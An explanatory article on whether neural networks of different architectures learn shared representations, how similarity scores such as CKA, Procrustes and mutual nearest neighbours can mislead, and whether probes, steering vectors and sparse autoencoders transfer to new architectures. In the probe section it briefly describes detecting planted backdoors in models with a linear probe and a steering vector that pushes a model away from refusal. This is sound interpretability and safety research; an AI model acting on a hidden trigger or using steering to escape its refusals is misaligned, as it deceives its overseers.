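# Do different neural network architectures learn the same representations, and would safety tools carry over to a new one?

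## What does it mean for two different networks to share a representation?

In machine learning, a representation is the vector of numbers that a neural network produces at a given place for a given input. A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights learned in training, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the new list to the next layer. The numbers between input and output are called activations. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, without requiring the activations to take any particular values.

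There is no obvious reason why two networks with different designs would produce the same activations. Their activation vectors may have different numbers of entries, and unit 17 in one network does not correspond to unit 17 in the other. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) reported that almost no single neurons or small groups of neurons had a match in another network. Yet *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) reported that networks trained on the same data learn rotated copies of one underlying representation. These findings are compatible because a rotation can mix all the units together while preserving the distances and angles between vectors.

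This kind of resemblance matters to AI safety because researchers inspect and influence models with tools that work on activations. They developed most of these tools on transformers, the attention-based design behind ChatGPT and Claude, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). But transformers may not stay dominant. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) suggested that future systems might use completely new architectures, and recurrent designs had already matched transformers of equal size at language modelling by then.

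### How information moves through four kinds of network

A convolutional network, for years the standard design for images, slides small grids of weights called filters across the picture. At every position, each filter produces one number, which is large where the patch underneath matches the filter's pattern. The next layer slides its own filters over those results, and pooling layers shrink the grid. Because each filter covers only a small patch, only the deeper layers combine distant parts of the picture.

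A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. Its layers then alternate between two operations. Attention computes, for each patch, a set of weights over all the patches and adds a weighted mix of their contents to that patch's vector, so opposite corners of the picture can exchange information in the first layer. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each vector on its own.

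An attention language model applies the same two operations to tokens, which are words or pieces of words, except that each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Every token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which each block of the network adds its output:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

Here ℓ numbers the blocks, and F_ℓ stands for the attention and MLP of block ℓ together. The stream at any depth is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything the blocks have added so far, which makes it a convenient place to look for representations. The model also stores a record of all earlier tokens and reads from it at each step, so the computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length.

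A recurrent or state-space language model replaces that growing record with a memory of fixed size, the recurrent state. In outline, at token t a block computes

s_t = A s_(t−1) + B x_t,  y_t = C s_t

where x_t is the block's input for the current token and s_t is the state. The matrix A determines how much of the old state survives, B what the new token adds to it, and C what comes out. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, write the output with an extra term, D x_t, through which the input bypasses the memory. In Mamba, a prominent state-space family, these quantities vary with the input, so the model can retain some tokens and forget others.

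Like a transformer, Mamba has a residual stream to which each block adds its output. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations. A recurrent language model therefore has two places to look for representations, the residual stream, which holds the current token, and the state, which compresses everything before it. A name from 500 words ago may be stored in the state but absent from the current token's residual vector.

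### Three tools that work on activations

The simplest tool is the linear probe. It gives an activation vector h the score

w·h

A linear probe scores a network's activations x for a concept by computing w·x (plus a constant, in most versions), where w is a vector of weights that researchers fit on labelled examples. A high score means that the concept is present. Barez and colleagues describe a safety use of the same formula. MacDiarmid and colleagues took models with a deliberately planted backdoor that behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. They built w from the difference between activations on "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The scores separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, meaning that a random triggered input had a more than 99% chance of scoring above a random untriggered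 one. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this success to how far apart the two groups of activations lay, so it is weak evidence that the method would work in subtler cases.

Steering changes the activations instead of scoring them. While the model runs, researchers replace h with

h + a·v

where v is the steering vector and the number a sets the strength. The usual v is a difference of means: the average activation on examples that show a behaviour, minus the average on examples that do not. Arditi and colleagues built one from prompts that a model refused and prompts that it answered, and could push the model towards refusal or away from it.

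A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

ĥ = Σ f_i(h) d_i, with f_i(h) = max(0, e_i·h + b_i)

Each direction d_i is a feature, and f_i(h) is the SAE's estimate of how much of that feature is in h. Training minimises the squared error between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the sum of the f_i, which keeps most of them at zero. The dictionary has many more features than h has dimensions. Wang, Ge and colleagues, for example, used 24,576 features for activations with 768 dimensions. A well-known feature from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet represents the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing it makes the model more likely to write about the bridge.

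All three tools rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a measurement version, in which a linear probe can read the concept, from an intervention version, in which adding a vector can change it. The first can hold without the second, because a probe may pick up information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Pushing along the probe's direction may then not change the output.

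### Four senses of "shared"

To compare two networks, researchers feed both the same inputs and collect each network's resulting vectors as the rows of a matrix. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, define two such matrices as equivalent if a transformation from a permitted set turns one into the other. Whether two networks share a representation therefore depends on which transformations are permitted. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that this choice is part of the claim, and that studies that don't state it may be testing different hypotheses under the same name.

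The loosest of the four senses in common use is neighbour agreement, which means that for each input, both networks place the same other inputs closest to it. For example, the pictures nearest to a particular picture of a spaniel are the same few pictures of dogs in both networks. It does not matter how much closer they are than the rest.

Distance agreement is stricter, because it requires every pair of inputs to be equally far apart in both networks, up to one overall change of scale. When this holds exactly, a rotation maps one network's vectors onto the other's, combined with a reflection, shift or rescaling if needed.

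Linear equivalence means that a single matrix M turns one network's activations into the other's, h′ = M h, for all inputs. Because M can stretch and shear as well as rotate, linearly equivalent representations can differ in both distances and nearest neighbours. Suppose three inputs have activations P = (0, 0), Q = (1, 0) and R = (0, 2), so the nearest neighbour of P is Q. Multiplying the first coordinate by 3 moves Q to (3, 0) and makes R the nearest neighbour of P. A linear map can also fit the data trivially. Yao and colleagues cite a result by Kornblith and colleagues that when the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, a measure that ignores all invertible linear changes cannot, in general, distinguish between any two representations. A fitted map is therefore evidence of a shared representation only if it also works on inputs that were not used to fit it.

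The strictest sense is causal agreement, which means that corresponding directions have the same effect in both networks. For example, if adding a direction v to one model's activations makes it refuse, adding the corresponding direction M v to the other model's activations makes it refuse too. Comparing activations alone cannot establish this, because the effect depends on how later layers use them.

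In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how wide this gap can be in a two-layer linear network, which is simple enough for exact proofs. The network's output is W₂W₁x and its hidden representation is W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden vectors but leaves the output the same. On a task of placing items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues arranged the hidden vectors into the outline of an elephant without changing any of the network's answers. Networks can also have identical hidden representations but different outputs. If only W₂ changes, neighbours, distances and linear equivalence are all perfectly preserved, but a direction that strongly affects one network's output may have no effect on the other's.

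This freedom is limited when networks have to withstand noise in their own weights, because they then have to adopt representations that reflect the task. Simulations with non-linear networks gave the same result. Real networks may well face similar pressures, so the elephant example shows what is possible but is little evidence of what is typical.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that two representations with the same information about the input support every task that depends on the input equally well. This doesn't contradict the previous point, because the theorem concerns the best decoder that anyone could attach to the activations, whereas causal agreement concerns the layers that each network actually has. They also note that agreement between models depends on how flexible the map between them may be,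 since vectors that differ under a linear decoder may match under a more expressive one, and that a map can exist in only one direction. For instance, a layer's output can be computed from its input, but if the layer discards information, no map can recover the input from the output.

### Three things that sharing might license

Someone who learns that a new network resembles an old one may hope to reuse a finished tool on it, to refit the same method to it, or only to find something readable in it.

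The most ambitious aim is to take a probe, steering vector or dictionary made on one model and use it on another through a fitted map. This seems to need at least linear equivalence, because neighbour agreement doesn't provide a matrix for converting the tool. Even with a good matrix, different tools need different conversions. Yao and colleagues point out that under h′ = M h, a steering vector v becomes M v, while a probe's weights w become (M⁻¹)ᵀw, which leaves every score unchanged. The stretch in the example above turns a steering vector (1, 1) into (3, 1) but probe weights (1, 1) into (⅓, 1). Using (3, 1) as the probe would reverse the order of Q and R, since the original probe scores R above Q and the wrongly converted one scores Q above R. The two rules give the same result only when M is a pure rotation.

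Linear equivalence is also enough for a probe, because a probe only reads activations. Even a one-way map from the new model's activations to the old model's would do, since the old probe could score the mapped activations. A steering vector has to be mapped from the old model to the new one, and it also requires causal agreement. If a dictionary is converted correctly, its features activate on the same inputs and to the same degree. But unless M is a rotation, the reconstruction errors change size, so the converted dictionary may differ from one trained on the new model. Steering with its features also requires causal agreement.

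Barez and colleagues distinguish strong universality, where networks converge on the same representations, from weak universality, where they learn similar algorithms but encode them differently. The platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that capable networks converge on one shared statistical model of reality, is a form of strong universality. If only weak universality holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not generalise to others.

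Refitting requires much less, because the method starts again from the new model's own activations and the two models don't need to resemble each other in any particular way. It needs access to the activations, suitable examples, and a concept that lies along a direction in the new model. For steering, adding that direction must also affect the output. Paulo and colleagues could therefore use the same difference-of-means formula for both the residual stream and the recurrent state. They make a similar observation about the tuned lens, a tool that decodes a model's provisional prediction of the next word from its middle layers. In principle, the tuned lens depends only on residual blocks that normalise their input, which modern recurrent models also have, so it carries over mainly because of the shared architecture.

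Similar representations in earlier models are still some reason to expect refitting to succeed, though Lee and colleagues caution that linear directions in one model do not guarantee them in another with different data or architecture. Success also depends on probing for the right concept. They describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. A team that had tried only the black and white probes might have concluded that the method fails on that model.

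Neighbour agreement may be enough to justify the most modest expectation, that a new network holds some readable information. If an unstudied network groups inputs much as familiar networks do, its activations must carry information about whatever sets those groups apart, and some probe could in principle extract it. That probe might not be linear. Lee and colleagues' counterexamples include a recurrent network that encodes a token's position in concentric layers, with no single direction corresponding to position.

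## How is similarity between networks measured, and when does the score mislead?

A similarity score reduces two networks' activation matrices for the same n inputs, X and Y, to a single number. Each matrix has one row per input and one column per unit. Researchers usually subtract each column's average first, so that a constant shift in the activations doesn't affect the score. The popular scores define similarity differently, so they can disagree about the same two networks.

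In the formulas below, Mᵀ is the matrix M with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

### Five ways to score similarity

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method from the 1930s, tests for linear equivalence. It finds a weighted sum of one network's units and a weighted sum of the other's whose values correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. That correlation is ρ₁. Further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, give ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, added a cleaning step. They first reduce each layer to its highest-variance directions, keeping enough to cover 99% of the variance, because many of the remaining directions are mostly noise. The score is the average correlation over the m directions of the smaller reduced layer:

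SVCCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_m) / m

CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear map of either layer, even one that stretches some directions a thousandfold. SVCCA does too, as long as the map doesn't change which directions make up the 99% of variance that SVCCA keeps.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued that this is too permissive. They proved that such a score cannot tell networks apart once a layer has as many units as there are inputs. This matters in practice because some convolutional layers have more units than the training set has images. They also argued that the scale of a direction is informative, since networks trained from different random starting weights tend to agree on their highest-variance directions.

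They proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is closer to distance agreement. For each network, it takes the table of dot products between all pairs of inputs. It multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the results, and scales the total so that identical tables score 1. For ordinary dot products this simplifies to

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a layer leaves linear CKA unchanged, but stretching only some directions changes it. To test CKA, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks that differed only in their starting weights, then matched each layer to the most similar layer in another network. The match was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time with CKA and at most 15.1% of the time with SVCCA. The gap was much smaller for transformers, where every measure did clearly better than guessing.

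The Procrustes distance is the gap that remains after rotating one network's activations as close as possible to the other's. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, brought this older statistic back into the comparison of networks. With R ranging over rotations and reflections,

d² = min ‖Y − XR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖₊

where ‖M‖₊ is the sum of the singular values of M, the factors by which M stretches space along its main axes. After scaling X and Y to size 1, d² runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2. It is unaffected by the same changes as CKA. It also has a practical advantage, because the best R is itself a map that could convert a probe or steering vector.

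Mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN) measures neighbour agreement. If N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in one network and N_Y(i) the corresponding set in the other, then

mKNN = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

where the bars count the inputs that appear in both sets. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, chose this score after CKA had shown them only a very weak trend. Their reason was that CKA demands agreement on all pairs, and it may not matter whether two models agree on how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. But mKNN ignores the distances themselves, and even the order of the neighbours within the set. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that this falls short of the hypothesis, which in its idealised form implies that pairwise distances agree as well.

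Model stitching tests whether one network can work with another's activations. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it further. They remove the first ℓ layers of a network A and feed the rest, A_(>ℓ), with the output r of another network's lower layers. A small connector s sits between the two parts, and only the connector is trainable. The score is the resulting increase in error:

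penalty = min over s of Loss(A_(>ℓ) ∘ s ∘ r) − Loss(A)

The connector has to be simple, usually a linear map, or it could learn the task by itself. To check this, Bansal and colleagues stitched in the lower layers of an untrained network, and the penalty was high, especially when the networks were joined at later layers.

Stitching isn't affected by differences that the connector can undo or that A's upper layers don't use. For example, adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a layer lowers its CKA with other layers, but a connector can discard those coordinates. The two scores also differed when Bansal and colleagues compared an image classifier trained on labels with one that had learned its features without labels. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 percentage points.

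The penalty can also be negative. Lower layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. A symmetric score such as CKA cannot show this kind of improvement.

Of the five measures, stitching comes closest to testing causal agreement, because the activations pass through layers that a network uses. However, it provides evidence about only one task. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which networks agreed functionally although their internal representations did not align. Stitching also requires a training run for each comparison, and Bansal and colleagues warn that choosing a connector between different architectures is difficult.

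### A worked example with seven inputs

Two networks can get a high similarity score and still differ in a way that matters for probes. In a small example, the inputs are the whole numbers x from −3 to 3. Network A stores two numbers for each input, (x, 0.1x²), and network B stores only x.

For mKNN with k = 2, network B is easy. The two nearest neighbours of −3 are −2 and −1, those of 3 are 2 and 1, and every other input has the numbers on either side of it. In network A, the squared distance between inputs x and y is

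(x − y)² + 0.01(x² − y²)²

This gives 1.25 from −3 to −2, 4.64 to −1 and at least 9.81 to the others, so the neighbours of −3 are again −2 and −1. The neighbours of −2 are −1 (1.09) and −3 (1.25), and the next closest input is 0 (4.16). The neighbours of −1 are 0 (1.01) and −2 (1.09), and the next closest is 1 (4). The neighbours of 0 are −1 and 1 (both 1.01), and the others are at 4.16 or more. The positive inputs mirror the negative ones. Every neighbour set is the same in both networks, so mKNN is exactly 1.

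For CKA, the columns need an average of zero. The values of x already have one. The values of 0.1x² average 0.4, and subtracting this leaves 0.5, 0, −0.3, −0.4, −0.3, 0 and 0.5. The squares add up to 28 for the x column and 0.84 for the other. Multiplying the two columns together and adding up gives 0, because each positive x cancels its negative counterpart. Therefore:

- XᵀX has 28 and 0.84 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so ‖XᵀX‖ = √(28² + 0.84²) ≈ 28.0126.
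- YᵀY is the single number 28.
- YᵀX is (28, 0), so ‖YᵀX‖² = 784.
- CKA = 784 / (28.0126 × 28) ≈ 0.9996.

Suppose someone wants a linear probe for "x is at least 2 in size", which is true of −3, −2, 2 and 3. In network A, the weights (0, 1) and the constant −0.25 give the score 0.1x² − 0.25. This score is positive for those four inputs and negative for the other three, so the probe classifies all seven correctly.

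In network B, every linear probe has the form wx + c, so its score at 0 is the average of its scores at −2 and 2. If it scores both of those inputs as positive, it also scores 0 as positive, but 0 is a negative example. No linear probe can therefore classify all seven inputs correctly. The best one gets five right, for instance by answering yes whenever x is above 1.5. Its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance, because it ranks 2 and 3 above all the negative examples and −3 and −2 below them.

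Network B still contains the information, since a non-linear probe could square x. But only A has the direction that a linear probe would use, and it accounts for just 3% of A's variance. CKA uses squared variances, so this direction makes up less than 0.1% of ‖XᵀX‖². A linear probe can still use it, because the probe's weight on a small coordinate can be as large as necessary.

If A stored x² instead of 0.1x², its probe would work exactly as well as before, but most of the scores would change considerably.

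| | A stores (x, 0.1x²) | A stores (x, x²) |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.9996 | 0.32 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| mKNN, k = 2 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Best linear probe in A | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Best linear probe in B | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

SVCCA stays at 1 because B has only one direction, and A contains a perfect copy of it. Stitching can detect the difference, but only when B's lower layers feed A's upper layers. Suppose A's upper layers apply the probe above. A linear connector from B can give them only linear functions of x, so the stitched network gets at most five of seven right, a penalty of 29 percentage points. In the other direction, the connector drops A's second coordinate and passes on x, so there is no penalty.

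### The same failure in a real language model

Ding and colleagues found a similar blind spot in tests on BERT, a transformer language model from Google. They deleted principal components, the directions in which activations vary, from the activations of its last layer, starting with those of least variance. At each stage they trained a linear probe to tell positive sentences from negative ones. Their standard for a noticeable difference was the distance between two BERT models trained from different starting weights.

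By that standard, CKA did not detect a difference until 97% of the components had been removed, by which point probe accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). The Procrustes distance detected a difference at about 85% of components removed, when probe accuracy was 70%, and a weighted version of CCA did so at about 55%, when probe accuracy was 75%.

The weighted CCA had the opposite fault. When two BERT models differed only in their starting weights, it rated their seventh layers as less similar to each other than the seventh layer was to any other layer of the same model. Anyone relying on it would conclude that retraining a network changes its representations more than moving from one end of the network to the other. Procrustes performed most consistently, though CKA was slightly better at tracking how probe accuracy varies with depth in BERT.

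The more worrying result for safety tools is that similarity scores on ordinary text were a poor guide to how models handled inputs unlike the training data. A monitoring probe has to work in such unusual situations. Ding and colleagues trained 100 smaller BERT models with different random seeds and tested them on unusual sentences, such as ones that depend on antonyms or numbers. They then checked whether models with more similar activations on ordinary text also had more similar accuracy on the unusual sentences. The rank correlation, where 1 would be perfect, stayed below 0.25 for all three similarity measures.

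*ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark, tests whether similarity scores track differences in models' predictions and whether they can separate groups of models that researchers deliberately made different.

### Why wide and deep networks look more alike

The scores above can also be too high for purely statistical reasons. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two, the networks' width and depth.

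Width matters because CKA is above zero even for unrelated activations. If X and Y are independent random noise with d columns each, any column of X will still correlate slightly with any column of Y by chance, and the expected square of their covariance is 1/(n − 1). There are d² such pairs, so the expected sum of the squared covariances is d²/(n − 1). After CKA's scaling, the chance level grows roughly in proportion to d/n.

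For Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction, the chance level is about d/(n + d), where n is the number of inputs and d is the number of dimensions. With 1,024 inputs, unrelated activations would score about 0.5 if they had 1,024 dimensions and about 0.8 if they had 4,096. Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so their chance level is usually lower, but it still tends to rise with width.

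Gröger and colleagues prove that the same inflation occurs when two networks do share something. In their noisy model, CKA approaches 1 as width grows with the number of inputs fixed, whatever the true similarity. This happens because a limited number of random vectors in a very high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to one another. Both networks' tables of dot products then look the same, with large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere.

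The Procrustes score has a similar problem. SVCCA is much less sensitive to width because it first reduces each layer to a small number of directions.

Nor does width affect the chance level of mKNN. If two networks are unrelated, each input's k neighbours in one are a random draw from the other n − 1 inputs as far as the other network is concerned. The expected overlap is k²/(n − 1) inputs, and dividing by k gives

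chance level of mKNN = k / (n − 1)

The score expected by chance is about 0.01 when k = 10 and n = 1,024, the settings Huh and colleagues used for images and captions. In the seven-input example it is 2/6, or one third, so even there a score of 1 is well above chance.

Having more layers to compare inflates the similarity score. Researchers rarely know which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so many, including Huh and colleagues, compare all pairs of layers and report the best score. With more pairs, the best score tends to be higher by chance. Two ten-layer networks have 100 pairs, and the highest of 100 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. For a 25-layer and a 40-layer network, which have 1,000 pairs, it is 3.2. The real effect is in the same direction but smaller, because neighbouring layers resemble each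 other. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so raw CKA could rise with model size even if the models' representations were not converging.

### Correcting a score by shuffling

Null calibration, the remedy that Gröger and colleagues propose, measures the chance level directly instead of relying on a formula. It works with any score:

1. Compute the score for the real data, with each row of X paired with the row of Y for the same input.
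2. Put the rows of Y in a random order and compute the score again. If the inputs are pictures and captions, each picture now has some other picture's caption. The geometry within each network is unchanged, and only the correspondence between them is gone.
3. Repeat this many times. Gröger and colleagues used 200 shuffles in their tests on synthetic data.
4. Sort the real score together with the 200 shuffled ones, and take the value at the 95% position as the threshold τ. With 201 scores, that is the 191st from the bottom.
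5. If the real score is no higher than τ, the calibrated score is 0. Otherwise it is (score − τ) / (1 − τ), for any measure with a maximum of 1.

Suppose two pairs of networks both have a raw CKA of 0.80. The calibrated score is 0.05/0.25 = 0.20 for a pair of very wide networks with a τ of 0.75, and 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.78 for a narrower pair with a τ of 0.10. The shuffles also give a p-value, the share of the 201 scores that are at least as high as the real one.

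To correct for depth, each shuffle must apply the same new order to every layer of the second network. Researchers then recompute the whole table of layer pairs, take its maximum, and compare the real maximum with these shuffled maxima. In simulations with pure noise, this procedure kept scores level as depth increased, while calibrating each layer pair separately and then picking the best still produced scores that rose with depth. When Gröger and colleagues applied the full procedure to the platonic representation hypothesis, most of the apparent convergence in CKA disappeared, while that in mKNN remained.

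The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in clusters, such as several frames from each of a few videos, the shuffling has to account for the clusters. Any such correction removes similarity that arises by chance, but it cannot make a score sensitive to something the score does not measure. In the seven-input example, mKNN would still be 1 and CKA about 0.999 after calibration, and the probe would still fail in network B.

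### How mKNN depends on the pool of inputs

Although mKNN almost entirely avoids the width problem, its score depends heavily on how many inputs there are to choose neighbours from. Koepke and colleagues compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, and the score was 0.135 with k = 10. When they searched for neighbours of the same 1,024 queries among 15 million images and captions, the score fell to 0.008.

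Chance agreement doesn't explain this, since subtracting it changes the original score by less than 0.01. In a small pool, the nearest neighbour of a car may be some other vehicle in both models because nothing closer is available. In a large pool, the vision model may find cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. Both choices are reasonable, but they don't overlap. When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1% of the inputs as the pool grew, the score remained stable. Two vision models or two language models also continued to agree in the larger pool.

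An mKNN score therefore means little without k and n. With 10 neighbours out of 1,024 inputs, it mostly shows whether two networks agree on broad categories. Agreement at every k would be a much stronger finding because, barring ties, both networks would then rank the other inputs in the same order of closeness to each input.

### How a few very large activations distort the scores

In many transformers, a few activations are far larger than the rest. Since CKA depends on squared variances, a coordinate 100 times as large as the others has 10,000 times their variance and 100 million times their weight in ‖XᵀX‖². The score can then depend almost entirely on whether the other network has a similar dominant coordinate.

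In the seven-input example, suppose network A, in its original form, gains a third coordinate that equals 100 when x = 3 and 0 otherwise. CKA with network B falls from 0.9996 to about 0.38. But mKNN falls only to 0.93, because the only change in neighbours is that 2 no longer has 3 as one.

mKNN could still mislead if the large coordinate varied across all the inputs, because that coordinate would dominate the distances and determine the neighbours. Huh and colleagues guarded against this by cutting off activation values above the 95th percentile.

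Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, ran into the problem twice. The study represented each word or phrase by averaging the activations of its tokens. At first, almost any two words in the attention models that read from left to right had a cosine similarity near 1, meaning that their vectors pointed in almost the same direction. An enormous activation at the first token dominated the averages, so the study left that token out.

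The scores still gave strange results afterwards. Cárdenas Piepereit compared the middle layers of two small language models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base, and then those of untrained copies with random weights. Here a higher value on any of the three scores means the layers are more alike.

| | Trained models | Untrained copies |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.11–0.12 | 0.95 |
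| mKNN | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

If the CKA scores were accurate, training would have destroyed a strong similarity between two random networks. The mKNN scores suggest that training made the models three to six times more similar, which is far more plausible. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversal to a few very large activation dimensions in the trained models. The next experiment, which trained a small network to map one model's activations to another's, therefore used mKNN as the main similarity score. Cárdenas Piepereit acknowledges making this choice after seeing the results.

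Large activations could well explain why the trained models scored so low, but the high score of the untrained copies may be due to width. The comparison used only 24 pairs of concepts, or at most 48 inputs, while the two models' activations have 896 and 768 dimensions. With so few inputs, pure noise spread evenly over that many dimensions would have a CKA of about 0.95, so a score of 0.81 between untrained networks is not evidence of similarity. The study did not report CKA with the words in random order, which would settle the question. If the untrained copies still scored about 0.8, that score would be due to chance.

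## Do convolutional networks and vision transformers represent images alike?

Convolutional networks and vision transformers process images in a broadly similar order, from colours and textures to kinds of object. But their activations differ enough that researchers can usually tell from similarity scores whether two networks share a design, even when both learned from the same images.

### Nearest neighbours at different depths

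The most recent direct comparison, *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026), uses neighbours to compare ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with three transformers. Of these, the standard vision transformer (ViT) learned the same task as ConvNeXt, classifying ImageNet photographs. DINOv2 learned without human labels, and iGPT learned to predict the next pixel in a picture.

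Their score, information imbalance, takes each image's nearest neighbour in network A and checks how close it is in network B. With N images,

Δ(A→B) = (2/N) × average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A

where the closest image has rank 1. Δ is near 0 if both networks pick the same nearest neighbours and about 1 if the networks are unrelated. Width doesn't change that chance level, so the inflation that affects CKA does not arise. Mahaut and Baroni used 10,000 images, so a Δ of 0.5 means that the nearest neighbour in one network has an average rank of about 2,500 in the other.

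Layers generally predicted each other best at similar relative depths. iGPT was the exception because all its layers were much alike. Between ConvNeXt and the late layers of DINOv2, Δ was around 0.5 in both directions, which is better than chance but far from close agreement. ViT shares DINOv2's design, but its match with those layers was not clearly better than ConvNeXt's. Δ was about 0.6 when ViT's layers predicted DINOv2's late layers, and 0.4 or lower in the other direction.

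The training task explained better than the architecture whether a network's later layers still grouped images by simple visual properties, such as warm colours or a rough texture. In the early layers of all four networks, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared such a property with it, compared with about 15% expected by chance. This share stayed high in the later layers of DINOv2 and iGPT but fell considerably in those of ConvNeXt and ViT, the two classifiers, which have little use for details like background colour once they have recognised the object.

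The designs differed most clearly in how smoothly the representation changed with depth. Neighbouring layers of the transformers resembled each other, while ConvNeXt's representation jumped back and forth. Linear probes showed the same pattern. In ConvNeXt, probes for pizza reached 100% accuracy in an early layer, dropped to 50% for several layers and later spiked again. The best layer for probing also varied by class, so someone probing such a network might need to search for the best layer for each concept.

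Some of these jumps are probably noise. Mahaut and Baroni tested the probes on a tenth of ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images per class, so each test had only about five positive examples. But iGPT and ViT were tested on equally few examples, and their curves were smoother. Architecture may not fully explain the jumps either, since ConvNeXt models trained with other methods changed more smoothly, though still less smoothly than DINOv2 or ViT.

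### Which layers match

The original comparison of the two designs, *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021), covered two ResNets, which are convolutional networks, and four sizes of vision transformer (ViT). Most of the models had learned to classify images from JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million pictures. Because these models shared the same data and task, differences between them should come mainly from the architecture and the details of training.

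They computed CKA for every pair of layers, counting intermediate steps such as normalisation as separate layers. Lower and higher layers were quite similar in a ViT but much less similar in a ResNet, where the layers fell into distinct stages.

The lower half of the ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT, and the upper half of the ResNet resembled about the next third. For example, the first 60 layers of a ResNet-50 matched about the first 25 of the ViT-B/32 model, and the first 100 layers of a ResNet-152 matched about the first 30 of the much larger ViT-H/14. A ViT therefore seems to need fewer layers to reach a similar representation. The final third of the ViT was less similar to every layer of the ResNet.

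This correspondence depends on the training data. *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* repeated the comparison in 2023 with much less data and found a similar pattern on one dataset. On another, the ViT needed more layers to reach the ResNet's representation than in the earlier comparison.

### Why the layers differ

Raghu and colleagues offered three explanations, starting with how early each network can combine distant parts of a picture. An attention layer has several heads, each with its own set of weights over the patches. In the lowest layers of the ViTs, some heads attended mostly to nearby patches and others to the whole picture, whereas a ResNet's early filters cover only small areas. To test whether this matters, they took groups of heads from the first block, ranging from the most local to the most global, and compared their output with the ResNet's lower layers.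 The more global the heads were, the less similar their output was.

The local heads also depended on the amount of training data. When the two largest ViTs were trained on ImageNet alone, their lower layers did not learn to attend locally, and the models performed much worse. Large transformers seem to need enough data to learn some of the local processing that is built into convolutional networks.

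The second explanation is skip connections, which add each block's input to its output and so create the residual stream. Both designs have them, but in the ViT the skipped input was much larger relative to what each block added, which helps explain why the ViT's layers resemble one another. When Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs without the skip connections in one block, the layers before that block were not very similar to those after it. Removing them from a middle block lowered accuracy by 4%.

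Skip connections may also explain why the match with the ResNet ends. A standard ViT has an extra vector, the CLS token, which it uses for the final classification. In the first half of the network, skip connections carry this vector through mostly unchanged while the blocks update the vectors for the image patches. In the second half, the patch vectors pass through mostly unchanged and the blocks mainly update the CLS token, which a ResNet does not have.

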